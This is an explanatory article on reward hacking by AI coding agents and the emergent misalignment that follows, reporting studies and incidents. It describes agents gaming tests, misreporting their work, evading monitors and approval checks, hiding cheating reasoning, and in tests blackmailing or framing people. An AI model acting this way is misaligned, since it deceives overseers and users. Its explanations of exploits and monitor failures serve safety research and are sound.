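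Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive from both districts wherever the officer goes. Suppose the crime rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, so B should get 66.7% of patrols. If reports and police discoveries have equal weight, the formula in the paper gives B 73.2%. The reports reduce the error but never eliminate it.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the records of crimes that officers find themselves. If 90% of patrols go to district A and 10% to district B, the program ignores 90% of the crimes officers find in A and 10% of those they find in B. With equal crime rates, 90 discoveries in A and 10 in B become 9 and 9. In simulations with Oakland data, this brought patrols close to the estimated pattern of drug use. The method assumes that officers find crime at the true rate in both districts, so it wouldn't correct for officers who search one district more aggressively.

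### When outside data breaks the loop

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how much human data is enough to limit the growth of bias. In each round, people add $m$ new examples and the current model adds $k$. Suppose each model is at most $\delta$ more biased than its training data. If the bias settles at $B$ above the human level, the training data are above that level by $B$ times the model-made share. Hence

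$$B = \frac{k}{m+k}\,B + \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B = \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

If $\delta$ is 2 percentage points, the bias can't rise more than 4 points above the human level when half the new data come from humans, or 20 points when a tenth do. With no new human data, the formula sets no limit.

The protection is only useful if $\delta$ is small. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of women in a hospital, where two-thirds are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A program that always gives the more likely label calls them all nurses, like the photograph labeller that exaggerated its data. That makes $\delta$ 33 percentage points, and even with half the data from people, the limit is too high to rule out labelling every doctor a nurse. A program that labels a random two-thirds as nurses adds no bias on average. In Taori and Hashimoto's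 experiments with language models, drawing words at random according to their probabilities also kept toxicity and repetition more stable than searching for the most probable text.

Developers also have to know which data come from outside the model. As chatbots write more of the web, newly collected text contains more of their output. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers began watermarking their translation model's output because they worried about training on it later.

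Outside data can reduce a model's bias only to the level in the data themselves. People rarely mention goblins, so ordinary human text would be a good remedy for a model that mentions them too often. But human-written biographies still left Proskurina's model with a gap of about 12 points between men and women. How often residents report crime depends partly on how much they trust the police, so patrols based on reports alone could still neglect neighbourhoods where people have stopped calling.

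## Coding agents that pass tests without doing the task

OpenAI's reward for playful style depended on a vague quality. Code looks safer to train on because a computer can run it and check the result. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Developers usually reward it for passing unit tests, which are short programs that run the new code on particular inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. For a function that recognises prime numbers, one test might check that it returns "yes" for 7 and another that it returns "no" for 8.

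A function that returns "yes" for 7 and "no" for everything else passes both tests, so passing is only a proxy for working code. Tests also leave out much of what programmers need. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked at the work of early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that functioned correctly but wasn't easy to use as it stood, because of its formatting, general quality or test coverage. Those agents left the job unfinished, but others make the tests pass without doing it at all, which is the same kind of reward hacking as the boat's laps of the lagoon.

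### A clock that the agent could change

METR described this behaviour in June 2025 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) mention one of METR's examples in *ImpossibleBench*. In tests of models such as OpenAI's o3, a model tricked the scoring software by replacing the function that tells a program the time.

A scorer that rewards fast code reads the clock before and after running the agent's program, then subtracts. Suppose the program takes 60 seconds at first. An agent doing the task as intended might rewrite it to take 40. An agent that can replace the clock function can make the second reading one second later than the first. The scorer then records a time of one second, although the program is as slow as before. The subtraction is correct, but the scorer's designer had assumed that the agent would change only the program.

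METR also tested whether asking a model not to cheat would help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

| Version of the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| Asks for the kind of solution the designer had in mind | 95% |
| Asks the model not to cheat | 80% |
| Asks the model not to "reward hack" | 70% |
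| Explains that the work will help Alzheimer's research and asks for no shortcuts | 70% |

Rogero's table doesn't give the number of runs, but every figure is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 runs per version. The difference between 80% and 70% would then be only two runs, which chance could easily explain. Chance could also explain the rise to 95%, so the table doesn't show that mentioning the designer's intentions increased the cheating. But no version came close to stopping it.

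### How training strengthens a successful exploit

An undetected exploit earns the same reward as a real solution, so reinforcement learning strengthens it too. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes this happening while Alibaba's Qwen team trained a coding model. The training tasks came from real bugs in open-source projects. Git, the program that stores each project's history, can include the later change that fixed the bug, which an agent could find and copy. The team took the standard precaution of removing later changes and links to the online copy, but in later stages of training, agents tried to restore the links or download the project again.

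The report plots the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of such bugs, during training with and without a "blocker". The blocker rejects any command that contains both a link to a code repository and a word associated with downloading, such as "git" or "curl", and tells the agent that the action is prohibited. Without the blocker, the agent learned to retrieve the correct fix with various Git commands as it became more capable, so its score counted both bugs it had repaired and fixes it had copied. The team read transcripts of runs with the blocker and found that the cheating had effectively stopped. The agent also learned to work on a task for longer, with its average number of turns rising from 50 to 130.

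Figures from another training run give an idea of how strong the pressure can be. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that agents recovered the code they were supposed to write from copies left on the machine. They did this in 12.33% of all attempts at one group of tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. An attempt that used the exploit was therefore about five times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't:

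$$\frac{0.4284/0.1233}{0.5716/0.8767} \approx 5.3$$

If each round of training made the agent copy the mix of behaviour in its rewarded attempts, and this ratio stayed the same, each round would multiply the odds of the exploit by 5.3. The exploit's share of attempts would rise from 12% to 43%, then 80%, then 96%. Real training moves in smaller steps, and honest attempts also improve. In this case, the developers removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files.

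A developer who watches only for known exploits may miss new ones. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) tracked cheating in a training experiment by counting phrases such as "git log --all", a command that lists a project's whole history. That count would not have caught an agent that downloaded the project again, as Qwen's agents tried to do.

Reward hacking learned from one exploit can also carry over to other programming tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models in an environment that allowed cheating, then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of reward hacking rose from 3% before training to 38% afterwards. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 3% after training on example solutions and 17% after reinforcement learning.

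### Measuring how often agents cheat

To count cheating, researchers need to tell exploits from solutions. ImpossibleBench makes this possible by altering tests so that they contradict the instructions. The instructions might ask for a function that recognises primes, while one altered test requires it to answer that 7 is not prime. The researchers tell the agent to follow the instructions when the two conflict, so any agent that passes must have used a shortcut.

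Zhong and colleagues altered two existing benchmarks in this way. When they changed a single expected answer, GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairs to large projects, but 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, which are short self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions in the prompt not to. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned a special answer for it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. These rates apply to tasks with no honest way to pass, so they don't measure how often an agent would cheat on a task it could solve.

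Hidden tests can be used on solvable tasks. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, the biggest of which was to write the core of an operating system. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering results one at a time, while a hidden test asks for all three in one query. The measure of reward hacking is the difference between the two pass rates:

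$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Nearly all agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, typically scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. For example, a database with a 47-point gap might pass 97% of the visible tests and 50% of the hidden ones. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

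A gap can also appear when an agent attempts the task honestly but does it poorly. For example, it may write joining and grouping correctly but fail to make them work together. SpecBench counts this as reward hacking too, so its figures are a better guide to how far visible tests overstate quality than to how often agents cheat. The largest gaps occurred on the largest programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs.

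*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found hidden tests much less useful. A language model that judged each solution detected clear cases of cheating very well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. The coding problems came from LiveCodeBench, so the programs were short and had fewer features that could fail in combination.

Reviewers can also read transcripts, the records of what an agent did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to review transcripts of five models attempting cyber-security tasks, in which the agent has to find a hidden string without breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five sometimes attempted to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the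 reviewing model may have missed some cases.

A transcript can also show where a correct answer came from. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, audited Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successful attempts, the model retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the project histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

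If the 63% applies to that first score, the model had looked up the fix for about 55% of all the tasks, but its score fell only 14 points when it couldn't look fixes up. It could apparently solve most of those tasks without copying, unless some leaks remained. An agent may therefore take a shortcut because it is easier, even when it could solve the task without one.

### Whether more capable models cheat more

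Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong's team found that they generally did, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Rogero, Cursor found the same general trend, except in GPT models. In SpecBench, the weaker models had larger gaps. AISI found no clear trend and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a good deal, not just its capability.

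Some of this conflict may come from what the studies measure. Greater skill lets an agent solve more tasks honestly, but also helps it find exploits. Suppose an agent solves a share $h$ of ordinary tasks honestly and finds an exploit with probability $e$ on each of the rest. Its cheating rate is $(1-h)e$.

| Agent | Solves honestly ($h$) | Finds an exploit otherwise ($e$) | Cheats on ordinary tasks | Cheats on impossible tasks |
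|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 40% | 30% | 18% | 30% |
| Stronger | 80% | 60% | 12% | 60% |

The stronger agent cheats less on ordinary tasks but twice as much on impossible ones, where $h$ is zero. ImpossibleBench would therefore tend to show cheating rising with capability, even if cheating on ordinary work were falling. SpecBench would tend to show cheating falling with capability, partly because a stronger agent leaves less work unfinished. The table assumes that agents first try to solve the task honestly, but Cursor's results suggest they don't always do so.

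### Why two tests can rate one model differently

CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying someone else's work. In October 2026, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported scores of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. These are the most recent rates for leading models, but both the rates and the ranking could be different on the tasks a company would give an agent.

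Results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the choice of test can matter. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. But in AISI's tests, Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs, less often than the older GPT-5.4. METR used software tasks, while AISI used cyber-security tasks. The two kinds of task offer different opportunities to cheat and have different rules about what counts as cheating.

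Tests also differ in their instructions and in how they calculate the cheating rate. On one set of impossible tasks, GPT-5's rate was 92% or 1% depending on the prompt. The exploit in *Maco-RL* appeared in 12% of all attempts and 43% of successful ones. A test that counts failed attempts to cheat will also give a higher rate than one that counts only successful cheating.

Cheating also makes a model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers its test unreliable for horizons as long as the higher figure. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications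 and legal staff had to approve its post about the evaluation.

### Outside the tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the results. In METR's reconstruction, the agents' motive was to understand how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

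Coding agents misreport what they have done and avoid checks on it even in ordinary programming work, where there is no benchmark score. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, examined 8,600 real sessions from a public collection and from the research group's own work. It looked for "overselling", in which an agent claims more success than the evidence supports, and "monitor evasion", in which it weakens a review process without permission. In the public collection, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion, where "severe" means that the case was blatant or had serious consequences.

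In one session, a project's rules required somebody to approve changes before they were merged into the main version. The agent switched off the requirement, merged its own changes and switched it back on. In another session, a faulty tool returned sixteen blank replies to questions for the user. The agent made up an answer to each question and recorded them all as the user's decisions.

At a rate of 1.9%, a programmer who runs ten sessions a day would see a severe case of monitor evasion about once a week. A language model judged the transcripts using instructions that Transluce had refined by checking examples by hand. Transluce warns against using the figures to compare models, because each model worked on a different set of sessions. Agents that disabled checks often reasoned that doing so was "pragmatic", especially when they considered the change minor. This behavior looks more like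 haste than an attempt to raise a score, though training on tests could have encouraged it.

### Stronger tests, clearer instructions and human review

Closing a loophole usually stops agents from using it. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating nearly to zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored their performance. This stopped Claude Opus 4.1 from changing the tests, its usual trick, but left other tricks available. Qwen's blocker involved a similar compromise. The team couldn't disconnect agents from the internet because agents need it to install software and read documentation.

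The Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents improve, so developers have to keep improving their checks. In its experiments, well-designed checks suppressed reward hacking. Agents might still find loopholes that a later check doesn't cover, as they did when the team removed the project histories.

Clearer instructions reduce cheating in some models far more than METR's experiment suggests. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on impossible versions of short problems. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated in more than 85% of cases under the loosest prompt, which asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all tests. The strictest prompt, which told the agent to stop and explain if a test was wrong, reduced the cheating rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On larger projects, a strict prompt made less difference, reducing GPT-5's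 rate from 66% to 54%.

Allowing the agent to stop and report an impossible task worked better on those projects. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. But when *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, seven leading agents used them in 57.1% of runs, and a prompt that stressed valid methods lowered that share by only 6.2 percentage points. A developer should therefore test a prompt on the model and the kind of task it is meant for.

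Human review can catch what tests miss, but agents write more code than people can read. Language models can review it first. In ImpossibleBench, they detected 86–89% of cheating on short problems and 42–65% on larger projects. If a monitor catches half the cheating and never raises a false alarm, a measured cheating rate of 10% means a true rate of 20%.

An agent's account of what it did is unreliable. In AISI's tests, models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Rogero cites research in which developers penalised models for reasoning about cheating, and the models learned to hide the reasoning while continuing to cheat. Transcripts may also be false. According to noze, 7% of those METR examined after the Hugging Face incident had been spoofed.

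### A learned goal or a misread task?

One explanation for this behaviour is that training on tests has taught agents to pursue high scores, even when they know that the user wants something else. The other is that agents misread ambiguous tasks. A programmer who finds that someone has already fixed a bug would normally copy the fix, and an agent that does the same on SWE-bench may not realise that the researchers consider it cheating. AISI acknowledges that some of the models it tested may have misunderstood what was permitted.

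Misreading does not fully explain the cheating, because some agents evidently had an idea of what the task required and cheated anyway. Clear instructions nearly stopped GPT-5 from cheating on short problems, but o3's cheating rate was still 33%, and "Please do not reward hack" is hard to misread. Agents in BaitBench often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid. Rogero also quotes reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training, including "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

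In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 found a way to pass more than half of the tasks. When the researchers let it report a problem, which ended the session without a pass, it mostly gave up the chance to pass. An agent that simply pursued the highest score should not have accepted that option. This suggests that some cheating, at least by GPT-5 and o3, happens because the agent has no acceptable way to fail.

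The growth of cheating during training could reflect a learned goal of scoring well or a habit of doing whatever makes tests pass. Training rewards both in the same way, so test results alone can't distinguish them, just as the agents in CoinRun could have learned "go right" or "go to the wall". Researchers can test for the difference by changing what an agent believes about its grader. An agent that aims to score well should adapt to what it thinks the grader will accept, even when the user's wishes stay the same, whereas an agent with a habit of editing tests might keep editing them even when it knows the grader will ignore the edits.

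## How learning to cheat changes a model's other behaviour

Rewarding a coding agent for cheating on tests may also make it behave worse in situations unrelated to programming. The best-known evidence is *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025. Models that had learned to cheat on programming exercises went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety research.

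Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. Betley and others described it earlier in 2025, after fine-tuning models on answers containing code with undisclosed security holes. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), those models praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice when asked unrelated questions.

### How Anthropic's experiment worked

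Reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploit only if the model tries it, so the researchers first taught their models about some exploits. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a March 2026 reproduction by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes two versions of the experiment. In one, the researchers describe the exploits in the prompt and ask the model not to use them. In the other, they first train the model on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that discuss the exploits.

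A program could exploit the tests in three ways: by making every comparison come out true, by stopping before the tests checked anything, or by changing the report so that a failed test appeared as a pass. The models then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, taken from Anthropic's real training, where these exploits worked.

Afterwards the researchers ran six tests of other behaviour. In one, a model learns that its operators are about to install a system that can detect misconduct, and it has information it could use as blackmail to prevent this. In another, the model works as a trading assistant whose role will grow if one more human manager is found to have broken the rules, and it could frame someone.

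According to Golechha and colleagues, Anthropic found that the synthetic documents did not increase misconduct before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that learning to cheat, rather than the documents alone, caused the later increase. But this result may depend on how much of the text discussed cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that Anthropic avoided an initial increase with a mixture in which only 1% of documents described reward hacking.

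### Measuring the effect in an open model

Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so Jose and Stastny built an open version of the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They took 103 short programming problems and, as in ImpossibleBench, used altered tests so that a correct solution would fail. The prompt described exploits that would pass. In a control condition, the researchers closed the loopholes. They did five training runs in each condition, each with only 24 updates on four problems at a time.

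They then scored each model's misconduct on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight of the score's ten parts came from conversations in which another model played out 101 scenarios and a judge rated the replies. The other two came from the tests about the monitoring system and the trading assistant. A score of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean a model misbehaved in 30% of conversations.

Misconduct rose as models learned to cheat. By the end of training, these models cheated almost every time, and their misconduct scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Misconduct did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Those runs also included reinforcement learning on code, so that training alone can't explain the increase.

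### Why one kind of misconduct might lead to others

The proposed explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to associate cheating with other kinds of dishonesty, because people in stories and news reports often show both. Word vectors learned to link certain names with pleasant words in much the same way. Rewarding the model for cheating may then strengthen the associated traits along with the cheating.

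Suppose a reader meets a new character in a story and thinks there is a 1% chance that the character is unscrupulous. Unscrupulous characters take 60% of opportunities to cheat, and conscientious ones take 1%. Unscrupulous characters also sabotage a colleague's work 20% of the time, and conscientious ones never do. Bayes' theorem gives the reader's expectations after each piece of evidence.

| What the reader has seen | Chance the character is unscrupulous | Expected rate of sabotage |
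|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% | 0.2% |
| One case of cheating | 38% | 7.5% |
| Two cases of cheating | 97% | 19% |

The reader expects sabotage, even though none has appeared in the story, because cheats tend to do such things. A model that has learned the same associations could respond to rewarded cheating in a similar way, although training doesn't literally apply Bayes' theorem to a character.

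Jose and Stastny tested this mechanism by creating a new association. They trained Llama on about 19,000 synthetic documents claiming that reward-hacking models prefer consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge an action by its results. After the model had also learned to cheat, it gave such answers substantially more often. Neither training on the documents nor learning to cheat had a comparable effect on its own.

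The experiment shows that text can create such a link. It does not show that ordinary pretraining text had already linked cheating with sabotage, which Jose and Stastny only presume.

A smaller study by Taylor and colleagues (2025), *School of Reward Hacks*, fits the same explanation. They fine-tuned models on answers that exploited flawed grading in harmless tasks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, describe one such task, a thank-you note graded by counting phrases like "grateful". Taylor's team found that learning these tricks could also lead to misconduct elsewhere. Because the examples were harmless, the models can't have learned the later misconduct by copying them.

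### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

If the problem is what cheating implies about the cheater, changing that implication should help. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, then removes this instruction afterwards. Suppose a teacher in the story tells everyone to use a loophole, so that conscientious characters use it as often as unscrupulous ones. A reader who sees a character use it then learns nothing about that character's scruples, and the chance that the character is unscrupulous stays at 1%.

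One of Jose and Stastny's prompts told the model that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with such prompts still learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny report that these prompts prevented the wider misconduct more reliably than the other remedies Anthropic tested.

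Permission may not be the only reason inoculation prompting works. Two papers with the same main title introduced the method in October 2025. One of them, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This prompt explains the insecure code without making it acceptable, and the models rarely misbehaved afterwards under ordinary prompts.

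The other paper, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tested the idea on traits with no moral content. The researchers rewarded answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompt asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it would have without that request but kept almost none of the brevity. If a prompt already produces brief answers, the reward for brevity has little left to change. This explanation doesn't require the model to associate brevity with any kind of character.

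Jose and Stastny also tried to change the association before training began. They fine-tuned Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults in a developer's tests. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged in a debate. Yet in the four runs where this model learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than in any of the five cheating runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the probability of this result would be 1 in 126.

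The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct and also taught the model to praise cheating. A developer who only asked the model for its opinion would have thought the repair had worked.

Teaching a model good rules in advance has limits too. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, to follow a written set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. It still learned to cheat when they rewarded cheating on coding tasks, even when the training also rewarded following the rules. But it continued to cheat less on Taylor's non-coding tasks than the original model did.

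In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded both models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Before 92% of its harmful answers, the model that had learned the rules argued that they didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. Learning the rules affected the model's reasoning more than its final behaviour.

### Repairs that work only in some contexts

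Anthropic tried ordinary preference training on models that had learned to cheat. This improved their behaviour more in chat than in agent tasks, where they still misbehaved. Preference training consists largely of conversations, so a model can learn to behave well in conversations without changing what it does elsewhere.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for the same problem in models fine-tuned on bad examples. They tried several ways of preventing or removing misconduct, then asked the models questions in an ordinary form and in a form that resembled the bad training data. For the first three rows of the table, they created this resemblance by asking for the answer as a piece of Python text, and for the last row by saying that the answer was for a class.

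| Model and training | Misconduct on ordinary questions | Misconduct when questions resembled the training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

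Training on good conversations afterwards worked much better than mixing them in, but some misconduct remained. A change of subject could be enough to bring misconduct back. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were harmful when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the trip was for fishing.

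Inoculation prompts can become a cue for bad behaviour. Models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt behaved badly under some harmless prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". One explanation is that the models learned to misbehave when given an unusual prompt of this kind. A test without such a prompt would miss the problem.

To approximate reinforcement learning more closely, Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions. The exact inoculation prompt later produced misconduct in 11.6% of replies, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Prompts with a similar or opposite meaning produced none. Including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced misconduct. Inoculation during reinforcement learning may therefore leave less misconduct than these fine-tuning results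 suggest, but developers should still test the model with prompts like those used in training.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, published a way to distinguish a habit of cheating from a learned goal of scoring well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

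Researchers make two copies of a model and give them opposite beliefs. For example, the first copy might learn from synthetic documents that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and the second copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same programming tasks, with prompts that don't mention these preferences. If the first copy uses double quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

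The documents have to give the grader and the users opposite preferences. An early version described only one party's preferences, and models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model could then have adopted the grader's style to please users.

Let $p_1$ be how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and the other party doesn't, and $p_2$ how often when their preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

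$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive value means the model favours the grader. The researchers checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers think the original model's preference for the grader had persisted through that training.

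They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more. The versions' preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

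The researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't complete the task without breaking that promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in log-odds |
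|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so the documents did not make it less honest. But believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify a report. A company that tests such a model for honesty could get a good result because the model expects honesty to score well.

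Training on exploits had a similar effect. The researchers tested two models that others had trained to cheat, along with the originals. They measured how much, on average, each model's use of one coding style changed when they reversed the grader's preference. In gpt-oss-120b, the average change was 33 percentage points before training on exploits and 86 afterwards. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

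A fixed habit doesn't easily explain these results, because the models adapted to graders with different criteria. A model could also seek approval to protect some other goal, so the results don't show that a high score is the final aim. The o3 versions lacked the safety training that a company would normally add before release, so the figures give little evidence of how often a released model would break a promise.

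### Attempts to reproduce the effect

Golechha and colleagues trained open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most learned to cheat, but they did not consistently misbehave in other ways. The table shows some of the most misaligned models. The average covers all six tests adapted from Anthropic, and the other columns show the two tests that contributed most to it.

| Model | Source of the exploits | Average | Monitoring system | Trading assistant |
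|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |

For Olmo 7B, the trading test accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points. A general change of character should have affected more tests. Some of that model's misconduct may also have come from the rest of its training, because a copy trained without working exploits drifted in the same direction. Jose and Stastny report that inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in this reproduction, although it worked in their own.

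Golechha and colleagues wondered whether exploits that are harder to memorise would produce more misconduct. That hasn't happened so far. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 learned to cheat on a much more varied set of coding tasks, without hints or synthetic documents, and then scored about zero on the same six tests. Learning many particular tricks may make a model less likely to develop a general tendency to cheat.

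The synthetic documents are another possible cause. Before any reinforcement learning, training on such documents increased misconduct in two of Golechha's four models and, in Jose and Stastny's work, on the test about the monitoring system. Documents that discuss reward hacking as a single kind of behaviour could also help a model connect its own exploits with what it has read about cheats. Agents that discover exploits by themselves, as Qwen's did, may not make that connection.

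In the version with hints, the prompt also asked the model not to use the exploits, so rewarding cheating also rewarded disobedience. A model that learned to disobey might then behave badly elsewhere. Inoculation would prevent this too, because cheating would no longer disobey the prompt, so the success of inoculation doesn't show which explanation is right. But disobedience can't explain the misconduct of models that learned about the exploits only from documents, since nobody had told them not to cheat.

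The experiments also rewarded cheating unusually strongly. In Jose and Stastny's tasks, cheating was the only way to pass, whereas an ordinary training run rewards many honest solutions along with some exploits. Dubiński's mixtures of good and bad examples are closer to ordinary training. The results from them suggest that any resulting misconduct would be rare in general conversation and most likely in work that resembles the exploitable tasks, which makes up most of a coding agent's work.
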